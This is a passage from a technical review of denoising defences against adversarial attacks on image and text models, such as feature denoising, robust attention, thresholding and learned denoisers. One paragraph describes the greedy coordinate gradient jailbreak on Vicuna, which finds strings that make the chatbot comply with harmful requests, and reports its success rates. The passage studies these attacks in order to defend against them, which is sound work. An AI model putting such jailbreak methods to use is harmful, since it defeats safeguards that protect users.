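The block filters the feature map, mixes the channels at each position with a learned matrix $W$ (a 1 by 1 convolution), and adds the result to the unfiltered input through a residual connection. Xie and colleagues put four blocks into a 152-layer network, one at the end of each main stage. They adversarially trained the whole network on ImageNet, using targeted attacks with $\epsilon$ = 16 out of 256.

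With the Gaussian non-local filter, the block is effectively a self-attention layer. Averaging the vectors and then multiplying by $W$ gives the same result as multiplying each vector by $W$ first, so $W$ serves as the value matrix.

Because of the residual connection, the block's output still contains what the filter removes. If $D$ is a mean filter on a single channel and $W$ is the number 1, a constant pattern doubles in amplitude, while a pattern that the filter removes completely comes out unchanged. Fine detail therefore has half its former strength relative to the rest. The network can adjust this balance by learning $W$.

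The residual connection also lets the attacker's gradient bypass the filter, so even a median filter, whose derivative is zero for eight of the nine values in a 3×3 window, can't block it. PGD results for these blocks are therefore easier to trust than results for a filter that all the information must pass through.

Both additions were essential. Without the residual connection, training was unstable and the loss never fell. Without the 1 by 1 convolution, accuracy dropped from 55.7% to 52.1% under 10 PGD steps and from 45.5% to 36.8% under 100. The 36.8% is worse than the result with no blocks, since the plain network had 39.2% accuracy even after 2,000 steps. Adding filtered features at a fixed strength therefore did harm, and the blocks helped only when the network could learn how to combine those features with the originals.

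### The filter's share of the result

The best-known figure from this work is a rise from 27.9% to 55.7% accuracy under 10 steps of targeted PGD. The 27.9% belongs to adversarial logit pairing, an earlier defence that trains a network to give similar outputs for a clean image and its adversarial version. Xie and colleagues' 152-layer network, adversarially trained without any denoising blocks, already reached 52.5%. So 24.6 of the 27.8 points came from a different network and a better implementation of adversarial training, and the blocks added the other 3.2. Under 2,000 steps, the blocks raised accuracy by 3.4 points, from 39.2% to 42.6%.

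Even those three points are not all due to filtering, because the blocks also add layers. The researchers trained two control networks, one whose blocks had the 1 by 1 convolution and the residual connection but no filter, and another with four ordinary convolutional blocks. Under white-box attacks of up to 100 steps, every filter tested (mean, median, bilateral and non-local) beat both controls. Gaussian non-local means did best, with the dot-product version just behind. The paper plots these comparisons without listing the values, so the filter's own contribution is hard to quantify.

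Making the network deeper, without any filter, raised accuracy nearly as much as adding the denoising blocks did. Accuracy under a 10-step attack rose from 49.7% with 101 layers to 52.5% with 152.

The blocks also improved accuracy on clean images from 62.32% to 65.30%, a gain almost as large as the one under attack. The share of correct answers that survive 2,000 attack steps, roughly estimated by dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy, was 63% without the blocks and 65% with them. Most of the gain under attack therefore seems to come from the network classifying better in general after adversarial training, and only a small part from features that are harder to disturb.

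After ordinary training on clean images, every version with the blocks scored within about 0.2 points of the plain network's 78.91%. Xie and colleagues took this as a sign that the blocks remove noise that appears only under attack. Another explanation is that adversarial training is a much harder task, on which the network has not reached its limit, so any useful extra layer helps. The control without a filter counts against the simplest form of this explanation, but not against the idea that non-local averaging usefully combines information from distant parts of an image. Non-local averaging improved a smaller, 50-layer network by 0.7 points even on clean images with ordinary training.

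### Black-box tests

Xie and colleagues also tested their networks on images from the five best attacks in a 2017 competition, with $\epsilon$ = 32. An image counted as correct only if the network classified all five attacked versions correctly. The winning defence from that competition, Liao and colleagues' pixel denoiser, scored 0.04% on this test.

| Adversarially trained 152-layer network | Accuracy |
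|---|---|
| No added blocks | 43.1% |
| Four control blocks without a filter | 44.1% |
| Four blocks with mean, median or bilateral filters | 43.6–44.4% |
| Four blocks with non-local means, dot product | 46.2% |
| Four blocks with non-local means, Gaussian | 46.4% |
| Gaussian non-local means after every residual block | 49.5% |

The local filters did no better than the control, so these results give no evidence that smoothing a 3 by 3 window helps. Non-local means scored about two points above the control. The median filter didn't stand out, which suggests that the main benefit doesn't come from removing spikes.

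A similar network, with non-local blocks throughout, won the defence track of the 2018 competition. It faced 48 attacks that its designers had not seen, again with $\epsilon$ = 32 and the same all-or-nothing rule. It scored 50.6%, against 40.8% for the runner-up and less than 10% for every other team. The result shows that the whole system was strong against attackers without access to it, but it is little evidence about the filter, because the competition did not include the same network without one. Under 100 steps of white-box PGD at the smaller bound of 16, the winning network kept 40.4% accuracy, about five points less than the 152-layer network with four blocks.

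### Untargeted attacks and AutoAttack

All of the white-box figures so far come from attacks with random targets, which are harder to carry out than untargeted attacks. For example, getting a model to misclassify a dog as another breed is far easier than getting it to misclassify the dog as a space heater.

In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) ran untargeted attacks on the published networks, using the first 1,000 test images. With perturbations of up to 16/255, accuracy was 7.5% with the denoising blocks and 6.3% without them. They noted that perturbations had become visible at this bound, and that the attacked images seemed to contain parts of objects from other classes.

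Qin and colleagues then trained their own versions of both networks to compare them at 4/255. The network with the blocks did slightly worse, with 38.9% accuracy against 39.7%. That gap is only eight of the 1,000 test images, so neither test gives good evidence of a difference. Changing the training had a larger effect than adding the blocks. Their own method, which trains the network to have a nearly linear loss around each image, reached 47.0% in the same test with no filter.

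Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, also attacked the published network with denoising blocks, using a bound of 4/255. PGD with 20 random starting points reduced its accuracy to 43.5%, and choosing starting points that gave more varied outputs reduced it to 42.3%. Targeted PGD with 2,000 steps reduced accuracy to about the same level, but with a bound four times as large. They did not test the network without the blocks.

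The most recent comparison is in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which used the blocks as a baseline for its own defence on an adversarially trained 18-layer network for CIFAR-10. With the blocks, accuracy went from 44.11% to 44.57% under AutoAttack and from 45.90% to 45.82% under another combination of attacks.

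| Network and attack | Clean, without blocks | Clean, with blocks | Attacked, without blocks | Attacked, with blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, targeted, 16/256, 2,000 steps (Xie and colleagues) | 62.3% | 65.3% | 39.2% | 42.6% |
| ImageNet, untargeted, 16/255 (Qin and colleagues) | 64.1% | 66.8% | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| ImageNet, untargeted, 4/255 (Qin and colleagues) | 69.2% | 69.7% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
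| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack (Lao and colleagues) | 85.0% | 85.1% | 44.1% | 44.6% |

The denoising blocks raised accuracy under attack by more than about a percentage point only in the original setting, where they also raised accuracy on clean images. They had little effect on accuracy under attack in the tests where clean accuracy stayed about the same.

### Outlier-resistant attention

Ordinary self-attention is a weighted mean, so it has a mean's weakness for extreme values. Transformers work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or image patches. If $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$ and $a_j$ its attention weight, the output is $z = \sum_j a_j v_j$. Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, start from the fact that this is also the $z$ that minimises

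$$\sum_j a_j \|v_j - z\|^2.$$

Because the distance $\|v_j - z\|$ between a token $v_j$ and the output $z$ is squared, one distant token can shift the output a long way. Replacing the square with a penalty $\rho(\|v_j - z\|)$ that grows more slowly reduces this effect. Using the unsquared distance gives a version of the median for vectors. The Huber penalty is quadratic for distances up to $\delta$ and linear beyond that. The minimax concave penalty (MCP) stops growing at a distance $\gamma$, so tokens further away have no influence on the output.

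There is no direct formula for the new minimum, so the layer starts from the ordinary attention output and repeatedly reweights the tokens:

$$z^{(k+1)} = \frac{\sum_j a_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \max\Big(\frac{1}{\|v_j - z^{(k)}\|} - \frac{1}{\gamma},\, 0\Big) \text{ for MCP.}$$

For example, suppose four tokens with equal attention have the values 1, 2, 3 and 100. Their mean is 26.5. With $\gamma = 50$, the last token gets a weight of zero because it is 73.5 away from the mean, and the estimate after one round is about 2.05. The layer works in a trained transformer without retraining. With three rounds, it raised the running time of the language model BERT from 6.1 to 14.3 milliseconds.

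The limits of the median filter apply here too. If every token shifts by the same amount, the distances between tokens don't change, and the output shifts with the tokens. The method also takes the attention weights $a_j$ as given, but an attacker can change them by altering the queries and keys.

A further problem is that tokens carry different information, so the one that differs most from the rest may be the one that matters. Photographs mostly avoid this problem because neighbouring pixels are like repeated measurements of the same surface, and one that disagrees is probably wrong. Hou and colleagues found that the plain distance and MCP penalties reduced the accuracy of LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, too much. For models of that size, they recommend penalties that behave like ordinary attention at small distances.

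Han and colleagues take a similar approach but look for outliers among the keys as well as the values. With $k_\sigma$ for the Gaussian weight, $q_i$ for the query and $k_j$ for the keys, their output is

$$h_i = \frac{\sum_j \omega_j^{\text{joint}}\, k_\sigma(q_i - k_j)\, v_j}{\sum_j \omega_j^{\text{marginal}}\, k_\sigma(q_i - k_j)}.$$

The weights $\omega_j^{\text{marginal}}$ are small for tokens whose keys are unlike most others, and $\omega_j^{\text{joint}}$ are small for tokens whose keys and values, taken together, are unlike most others. One version computes these weights by reweighting, as ProTransformer does, but stops after one round to save time. Another computes them by solving an optimisation problem, which is slower.

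A third version uses the median of means. It draws random subsets of the tokens, computes the average Gaussian weight in each, and uses only the subset whose average is the median. The classical guarantee for this method requires most subsets to be free of corrupted values. In the language tests, each subset was 80% as long as the full sequence, so each token appeared in more than half of the subsets. The guarantee therefore fails if even one token is corrupted, although the method may still help in practice.

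#### A few bad words or many altered pixels

These methods should work best when the attacker changes a few tokens a lot, as most attacks on text do. In one of Han and colleagues' tests, the attack replaced selected words in Wikipedia articles with the meaningless token "AAA". Lower perplexity means a model predicts the next word better. The attack raised an ordinary transformer's perplexity from 34.3 to 74.6. With the median of means, it rose from 34.7 to 52.1.

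Hou and colleagues tested news classifiers with TextFooler, which swaps important words for synonyms until the label changes. MCP attention raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 19.7% to 39.2%, while clean accuracy fell by one point. Adversarial training on TextFooler examples reached 42.1%, and combining it with MCP attention reached 56.8%. The plain distance and the Huber penalty added only about four points, so most of the benefit came from ignoring distant tokens entirely. MCP attention also helped against attacks on graphs, which add or remove links to give a node a few misleading neighbours. At the largest attack budget on a citation network, it raised accuracy from 56.7% to 66.5%.

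The evidence is weaker for image attacks, which change every patch. Han and colleagues trained small vision transformers on ImageNet and attacked them with 20 steps of untargeted PGD at only 1/255. Accuracy was 41.8% with ordinary attention, 44.2–44.5% with the versions that reweight tokens, and 43.8% with the median of means. A full test of the median-of-means version would need expectation over transformation (EOT), because it chooses its subsets at random.

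ProTransformer's image results look much stronger. Without adversarial training, a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 went from 0.26% to 33.40% accuracy at 8/255. The attack was PGD with only seven steps, though, and the headline results combine the best figure for each bound from different settings:

| Vision transformer on CIFAR-10 | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 98.74% | 34.61% | 1.83% | 0.26% |
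| MCP, headline results | 98.40% | 77.39% | 48.11% | 33.40% |
| MCP, 3 rounds, $\gamma$ = 2 | 98.40% | 56.41% | 6.19% | 2.95% |
| MCP, 3 rounds, $\gamma$ = 4 | 95.79% | 65.15% | 12.65% | 6.47% |
| MCP, 8 rounds, $\gamma$ = 4 | 91.36% | 76.16% | 47.22% | 33.40% |

The setting that kept 98.40% accuracy on clean images had only 2.95% accuracy at 8/255, and the setting that reached 33.40% at 8/255 lost seven points of clean accuracy.

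The effect of extra rounds is also suspicious. Hou and colleagues report that the reweighting nearly converges within three rounds, yet going from three to eight raised accuracy at 8/255 from 6.47% to 33.40%. Longer loops can make gradients less useful to an attacker, so some of this gain may be gradient masking. Masking can't explain all of it, because clean accuracy changed too, which means the output was still changing after three rounds. Running PGD for hundreds of steps, or using BPDA to skip the loop, would help determine how much of the gain is real.

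Hou and colleagues ran an adaptive test on a chatbot, Vicuna. The attack, greedy coordinate gradient, uses the model's gradients to find a meaningless string that gets the model to comply when added to a harmful request. Strings made against another copy of Vicuna worked on the ordinary model 91.8% of the time. With Huber attention, this fell to 1.8% at $\delta$ = 0.1 and 21.8% at $\delta$ = 0.3. In the adaptive test, the attack used the gradients of the modified model with $\delta$ = 0.3 and succeeded 78.6% of the time after 20 attack queries, compared with 87.4% for ordinary Vicuna.

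## Thresholding and sparse activations

Thresholding sets each value to zero if it is small, regardless of the other values, whereas blurs, medians and non-local averages estimate each value from others. This relies on the signal being concentrated in a few large values and the noise being spread over many small ones, which is more often true of wavelet coefficients than of pixels.

### Wavelet shrinkage

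Wavelet shrinkage transforms a signal into wavelet coefficients, sets the small ones to zero and transforms the result back. The two usual rules for a coefficient $c$ and a threshold $t$ are

$$\text{soft: } S_t(c) = \mathrm{sign}(c)\max(|c|-t,\,0), \qquad \text{hard: } H_t(c) = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } |c| > t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Unlike soft thresholding, hard thresholding leaves large coefficients unchanged. It comes from a fixed penalty $\lambda$ on every non-zero coefficient, instead of a penalty that grows with the coefficient's size. Keeping $c$ adds $\lambda$ to the objective and setting it to zero adds $c^2/2$, so $c$ is kept only if $|c| > \sqrt{2\lambda}$.

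Take a clean row of values, 6, 6, 2, 2, which noise has turned into 6.3, 5.7, 2.2, 1.8. The Haar wavelet, the simplest one, gives four coefficients:

$$\tfrac{z_1+z_2+z_3+z_4}{2} = 8, \quad \tfrac{z_1+z_2-z_3-z_4}{2} = 4, \quad \tfrac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2} \approx 0.42, \quad \tfrac{z_3-z_4}{\sqrt2} \approx 0.28.$$

With $t = 0.5$, hard thresholding keeps 8 and 4, and transforming back gives exactly 6, 6, 2, 2. Soft thresholding usually leaves the coefficient for the overall average unchanged, so it keeps 8 and 3.5, which gives 5.75, 5.75, 2.25, 2.25. This also removes the noise, but it shrinks the step in the middle from 4 to 3.5.

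Suppose an attacker changes the clean row to 6.3, 6.3, 1.7, 1.7. No value has moved by more than 0.3, the largest change in the noisy row. The coefficients are now 8, 4.6, 0 and 0. The whole perturbation is in a coefficient that was already large, so neither rule removes it.

An attacker can also create a large coefficient where there was none. Let $w_k$ be the pattern that coefficient $k$ measures. If each value can change by at most $\epsilon$, the coefficient can change by up to $\epsilon\|w_k\|_1$. In an 8 by 8 block with a transform that preserves lengths, this can reach $8\epsilon$, whereas random changes of $\pm\epsilon$ typically move each coefficient by only about $\epsilon$. The threshold that Donoho analysed, rescaled to these units, would be about $2.9\epsilon$. It removes nearly all of the random noise, but the attacker can create a coefficient almost three times as large as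 the threshold.

### Removing the perturbation or hiding the gradient

Let $\eta$ be the most that an attacker can change a given coefficient. What a threshold does then depends on the coefficient's clean value:

| Clean coefficient | Largest output change, soft | Largest output change, hard | Gradient at the clean value |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $\eta$ below the threshold | 0 | 0 | Zero, correctly |
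| Within $\eta$ of the threshold | $\eta$ | $t + \eta$ | Zero if below the threshold, which is misleading |
| More than $\eta$ above the threshold | $\eta$ | $\eta$ | Same as without the filter |

A threshold $t$ reliably protects only coefficients more than $\eta$ below it, so it protects none if $t$ is smaller than $\eta$. Because perturbations grow as they pass through a network, a threshold that is high enough in the first layer may be far too low in a late one, and raising it removes more of the signal.

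A hard threshold amplifies a tiny perturbation that pushes a coefficient from just below the threshold $t$ to just above it, because the output jumps from zero to about $t$. The gradient at the clean value is zero, so an attack that relies on it doesn't find this perturbation. Thresholding can therefore make a network easier to fool, yet seem to make it more robust when tested with a weak attack. The obvious remedy is to test with BPDA, which replaces the threshold's gradient with that of a differentiable approximation.

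Soft thresholding has no jumps, but it also adds little that a network lacks. It equals

$$S_t(c) = \max(c-t,\,0) - \max(-c-t,\,0),$$

which is the difference between two ordinary activation units, each with a constant of $-t$. A network that would benefit from shrinkage could learn it without a special layer. And if $t$ is fixed while the network trains, the layer before it can double its weights, which doubles the features and in effect halves the threshold. Designs that set the threshold relative to the features avoid this.

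### WaveCNet

*WaveCNet* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses a wavelet transform in place of each step that shrinks the feature maps. The transform splits a map into one low-frequency band and three high-frequency bands, each with half the height and width. Only the low-frequency band, which holds the coarse outline, goes on to the next layer.

For a single row, the outline is

$$x^{\text{low}}_k = \sum_j l_{j-2k}\, x_j,$$

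where $l$ is the wavelet's low-pass filter, which moves two positions at a time. No coefficient's size affects what happens to it. WaveCNet discards all of the detail, large or small, so despite its origins in shrinkage it is a linear low-pass filter. An attacker can differentiate through it exactly.

With the Haar wavelet, the outline value for a 2 by 2 block $a, b, c, d$ is $(a+b+c+d)/2$, which is twice the block's average. The next layer's weights can absorb the factor of two, so this version amounts to average pooling. It removes a pattern that alternates at every position, but a wave that repeats every three positions keeps half its amplitude, and downsampling then aliases it. Longer wavelet filters separate the bands more sharply. Li and colleagues tried several from the Daubechies and Cohen families in VGG, ResNet and DenseNet classifiers.

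They argued that Xie and colleagues' filters act on all frequencies at once and easily damage the outline of an object, which would explain why those filters needed a residual connection for training to converge. WaveCNet leaves the outline intact. It was more accurate than the unmodified networks on clean ImageNet photographs and did better on ImageNet-C, a version with added noise and other corruptions. Applying wavelet denoising to the input image was significantly less effective against noise than applying it in layers inside the network.

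The evidence for robustness to attacks is weaker. Li and colleagues tested six attacks and concluded that the wavelet layers "reasonably improve" robustness, but their comparison was with normally trained networks, which have almost none. FrequencyLowCut pooling removes high frequencies more completely than a short wavelet filter, yet it helped little against PGD without adversarial training. Li and colleagues also assumed that most noise, including adversarial noise, is high-frequency, but the ImageNet results of Maiya and colleagues and of Niu and colleagues contradict this.

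### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced a network's activation functions with one that keeps only the $k$ largest values in a layer:

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

They set $k$ as a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the layer's size. For a layer with 64 feature maps of 32 by 32, $\gamma = 0.1$ keeps 6,553 of 65,536 values. They ranked the values across all channels together, which worked better than ranking each channel separately. Smaller fractions seemed to make the network more robust, but training slowed when $\gamma$ was 0.2 or less, so in those cases they started with a larger fraction and lowered it in small steps.

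This is close to hard thresholding, with the $k$-th largest value as the threshold. Doubling all the features doesn't change which ones are kept, so rescaling them doesn't get around the threshold. Xiao and colleagues presented the method as a way to make adversarial examples "evasive rather than eliminated", not as a way to remove noise. They chose a discontinuous function to make the network's gradient undefined at many points.

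For example, suppose a layer computes the values 5, 3.01 and 3.00 and keeps only the $k = 2$ largest, and the next layer has weights 1, 2 and −2. The score is $5 + 6.02 = 11.02$. If an attacker raises the third value by 0.02, it replaces the second, and the score becomes $5 - 6.04 = -1.04$. If the layer had kept all three values, the score would have changed by only 0.04. The gradient at the starting point does not reflect this jump, because the third value has no effect on the score there.

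Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide enough layer with random weights, even a small change in the direction of the input almost certainly alters the set of winners. In wider layers, smaller changes are enough. The set changes much less often when the weights change and the image stays fixed, which is why the network can still train. Xiao and colleagues expected BPDA to fail because an attacker would need a smooth approximation at every layer, and the errors would build up.

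Tramèr and colleagues began with ordinary PGD, running 400 steps where the original tests had used at most 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. When they plotted the loss near clean images, they found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a 0.1% change to the input. A gradient describes the slope of one stretch and misses the jumps, which account for most of the change in the loss.

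They did not need a stand-in for each layer. At every step they estimated an average local gradient from 20,000 noisy copies of the image, using noise with a standard deviation equal to the perturbation bound. This picks up the broad trend of the loss across the region the attacker may search. It is expensive, at two million gradients per image over 100 steps, but it left almost nothing of the defence:

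| ResNet-18 with k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Accuracy reported by Xiao and colleagues | Accuracy found by Tramèr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |

The second row is more damaging. Adversarial training alone gives substantial robustness, but adding the activation function destroyed it, probably because the training attack was too weak, as with ME-Net.

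The original evaluation included a black-box test, which should in principle reveal gradient masking. The test used adversarial examples made against an independently trained copy of the network. Tramèr and colleagues point out that two such copies can differ greatly internally even with the same architecture, and that transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Such attacks therefore can't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy. Attacks that query the defended network directly would have been a better check.

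AutoAttack includes one of these attacks, Square Attack, but still overestimated the defence's robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences mainly by AutoAttack, lists a different network with k-winners-take-all, an adversarially trained DenseNet-121. Its robust accuracy was 18.50% under the standard AutoAttack, but fell to 7.40% under one run of an automatic version of PGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, on a wide ResNet with ordinary activations, scores 44.04% on the same leaderboard.

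### Sign functions and sparse codes

A more extreme way to discard small variations is to keep only a feature's sign. In *Incorporating Hidden Layer representation into Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, Shen, Chen and Wang (2020) proposed an activation function that compresses the features, removing much of their information along with the perturbation. In ResNet-18, a sign function placed after the first convolution worked best. They reasoned that the early features are redundant, so the network can do without most of their detail.

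They trained without adversarial examples and reported accuracies under the Carlini–Wagner attack of 97.09% on MNIST, 89.03% on CIFAR-10 and 64.38% on ImageNet. The highest robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list is 73.71% at 8/255, from a very large network trained adversarially with an extra 300 million synthetic images. The two CIFAR-10 figures are not directly comparable because the attacks are different. Still, it would be surprising if adding a sign function to an otherwise normal network were enough to make it more robust than that one.

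Gradient masking is the more likely explanation. Like rounding, the sign function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so a Carlini–Wagner result without BPDA mostly measures how well the layer hides the gradient. BPDA could replace the sign function with a steep S-shaped curve on the backward pass.

The sign function also doesn't set small values to zero, which is what makes a threshold protective. Instead, it turns them into +1 or −1. Many first-layer kernels detect edges and respond weakly to flat areas such as sky. If a clean response is 0.001, lowering it by 0.002 changes the output from +1 to −1, the largest change the layer can produce. Strong responses are safe, but weak ones are more vulnerable than they were without the sign function. Shen and colleagues proved that their defence works in a simple case, but the proof doesn't show how many features of a real photograph lie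 close to zero.

*A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2020) describes a sparse-coding front end that discards weak responses. It first learns a large dictionary of small visual patterns without labels. It then describes each patch of an image by how strongly it matches each pattern, keeps only the strongest matches, and applies a threshold and coarse rounding to them. A decoder network turns this sparse code back into a grid of the original size for an ordinary classifier. The encoder also adds randomness, and all training uses clean images.

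The front end sets its threshold according to how much an attacker can change each match. If no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, the match with pattern $d_k$ can change by at most $\eta_k = \epsilon\|d_k\|_1$, and the threshold is a multiple of that amount. With a threshold of $3\eta_k$, a match whose clean strength is below $2\eta_k$ stays at zero under every attack within the bound, so the perturbation's effect on that match is really removed. But a match between $2\eta_k$ and $4\eta_k$ can cross the threshold, and the coarse rounding then makes the output jump. The attacker may also displace a pattern from the list of strongest matches, as with k-winners-take-all. The classifier's robustness depends on how many matches fall between $2\eta_k$ and $4\eta_k$.

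Bakiskan and colleagues reported robustness on CIFAR-10 competitive with adversarial training. That claim is hard to test because the selection step, the rounding and the randomness all interfere with gradients. A strong attack would need BPDA for the selection and rounding, averaging over the randomness, and probably a query-based attack as a check. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list of 99 entries includes neither this front end nor Shen and colleagues' activation function, so it has no results to compare with the original claims.

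### MeanSparse

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, started from networks that were already robust. They took adversarially trained classifiers and added a threshold at their activation functions, without training them further. A feature's typical value is often not zero, so the threshold removes small deviations from the mean. For a value $v$ in channel $c$, with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, the operator is

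$$M_c(v) = \begin{cases} \mu_c & \text{if } |v-\mu_c| \le \alpha\sigma_c,\\ v & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is hard thresholding of $v - \mu_c$. A single number, $\alpha$, sets each channel's threshold as a multiple of that channel's standard deviation. In a channel with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.8, $\alpha = 0.25$ gives a threshold of 0.2, so 1.9 and 2.15 both become 2, while 2.6 is unchanged. If the channel's values were normally distributed, this would replace about a fifth of them. A larger $\alpha$ blocks more of the variation available to an attacker, but it also lowers accuracy on clean inputs more.

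The idea is that small variations around the mean matter little for classifying clean images, but an attacker can exploit them. The first claim is well supported, since the operator reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.3 points in each of the eight networks listed in the project's code repository, SPIN-UMass' *MeanSparse*. It also made all eight more robust under AutoAttack, by 0.7 to 4.0 points.

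Amini and colleagues also tried an adaptive version of PGD, but only on ResNet-18, a much smaller network than the ones used for their main results. For those they used AutoAttack, whose gradient-based parts get a derivative of zero whenever a value lies inside the threshold. In the example above, the derivative at 2.19 is zero, even though raising the value by 0.02 would move the output from 2 to 2.21.

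RobustBench also lists results from AutoAttack's two automatic versions of PGD combined with BPDA. The table below compares them with the standard test. For the two ImageNet networks and the one attacked under the $L_2$ norm, the last column comes from a copy of the leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms, an index of research software. That copy gives the robust accuracy but not the attack used to measure it.

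| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, lowest listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, $L_2$ | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |
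| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 58.48% | 59.64% | 58.22% |

In all six cases, the gain under AutoAttack turns into a loss. The comparison is reasonably fair, because the networks without MeanSparse have no threshold for BPDA to bypass, so AutoAttack's gradients already work on them. The losses show that the operator did not help, but most are under a point, so they are weaker evidence that it does lasting harm.

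The losses are far smaller than those from k-winners-take-all, probably because the jumps are smaller. When a value crosses a MeanSparse threshold, the output changes by little more than $\alpha\sigma_c$, a fraction of the channel's ordinary variation, whereas k-winners-take-all can switch a value from zero to its full strength. Amini and colleagues also added their operator after adversarial training had finished, so it couldn't weaken the attacks used in that training.

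MeanSparse did not make normally trained networks robust, which fits the rule that a threshold protects only values the attacker can't push across it. In a normally trained network, the perturbation grows, probably to much more than a small fraction of a channel's standard deviation. Adversarial training keeps the perturbation smaller, so some values may stay within the threshold even under attack. The BPDA results suggest that these values contributed little to the attack's effect even before thresholding.

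The original MeanSparse paper reported records of 72.08% on CIFAR-10, up from 71.07%, and 59.64% on ImageNet, up from 59.56%. The ImageNet figures are for different networks, ConvNeXt-L with MeanSparse (59.64%) and Swin-L without it (59.56%). For ConvNeXt-L alone, MeanSparse raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.16 points. The paper on CLIPure, a later defence, uses the 59.64% result in its comparison, rounded to 59.6%. The lowest figure now listed for ConvNeXt-L with MeanSparse is 58.22%.

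In April 2026, MeanSparse networks ranked second and seventh on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list, and one ranked second on its CIFAR-100 list. These high ranks reflect the underlying networks, because the same network without MeanSparse ranks higher on both lists.

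## Learned denoisers for features and embeddings

A fixed filter depends on an engineer's guess about how noise differs from signal. A learned denoiser learns this difference from examples, usually by training to restore clean images or features from altered ones. It can therefore handle perturbations that are neither high-frequency nor sparse, provided they resemble the ones it trained on. But the denoiser is itself a network, so an attacker can try to fool it too.

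### A pixel denoiser trained on features

The high-level representation guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues edits pixels but learns from the error in the classifier's features. If $x$ is the clean image and $\hat x$ is the denoiser's output for the attacked version, the training loss is

$$L = \|f_l(\hat x) - f_l(x)\|_1,$$

where $f_l$ gives the classifier's activations at layer $l$. Training changes the denoiser's weights and leaves the classifier's alone.

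*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes three versions of the denoiser. One compares activations at the last convolutional layer, and another compares the logits. Neither needs labels, because the clean image supplies the target. The third uses the classifier's ordinary training loss, which requires labels.

This loss doesn't require $\hat x$ to look like $x$. Suppose a feature is the sum of two pixels, $x_1 + x_2$, and an attacker adds 0.1 to $x_1$. The denoiser can bring the loss to zero by subtracting 0.1 from $x_2$, although both pixels are now wrong. So the denoiser may learn to cancel the perturbation's effect on a particular classifier without removing the perturbation.

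The denoiser won the 2017 competition, by a significant margin according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025). It later scored 0.04% in a test by Xie and colleagues, which counted an image as correct only if the defence classified it correctly under all five attacks. A defence that classified 21% of images correctly under each attack, with independent failures, would also score about 0.04%. But an adversarially trained network with no filter scored 43.1% under the same rule, so the rule isn't the main reason for the denoiser's low score. The test's perturbation bound was 32, twice what Liao and colleagues had used in their own measurements, and a learned denoiser may fail on perturbations larger than those in its training data.

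### Denoising autoencoders in hidden layers

*Fortified Networks* (2018) puts the learned denoiser inside the classifier, by adding denoising autoencoders to one or more hidden layers. Such an autoencoder receives activations $h$ with random noise $n$ added, and learns a function $r$ that restores them by minimising

$$\|r(h+n) - h\|^2.$$

The argument for applying a denoising autoencoder to a hidden layer is that the features there have a simpler statistical structure than pixels. Directions that lead off the data manifold should therefore be easier to recognise, and the autoencoder can map the features back to it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) adds the practical reason that denoising autoencoders had already proved a poor defence when applied to pixels.

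The method also works alongside adversarial training. For an adversarial image, the autoencoder's target is the clean image's activations at the same layer. With several autoencoders, the combination did better than PGD adversarial training alone on MNIST and CIFAR-10, against both FGSM and PGD. It also beat thermometer encoding, but that is a weak comparison because BPDA later broke thermometer encoding. FGSM and PGD were not designed to target the autoencoders, so some of the gain could be gradient masking.

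Borkar, Heide and Karam (2020) proposed selective feature regeneration, which repairs only some of a network's channels. It defends against universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on most images. An attacker can change the output of a first-layer kernel $K$ by at most $\epsilon\|K\|_1$, as with the patterns in the sparse-coding front end, so channels whose kernels have large weights are the most exposed. The method ranks channels by this bound and trains small units to rebuild the activations of the most vulnerable ones. Universal perturbations are easier for these units to learn to repair because the same pattern appears on every image. It is harder to defend against an attacker who computes a new perturbation for each image and includes the repair units in the gradient.

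### Attacking through a denoiser

A single feature is enough to show what a denoiser can and can't do. Suppose its clean value is always $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, both equally common, and the denoiser trains on Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The function with the lowest average squared error is

$$r(v) = \tanh(v/\sigma^2).$$

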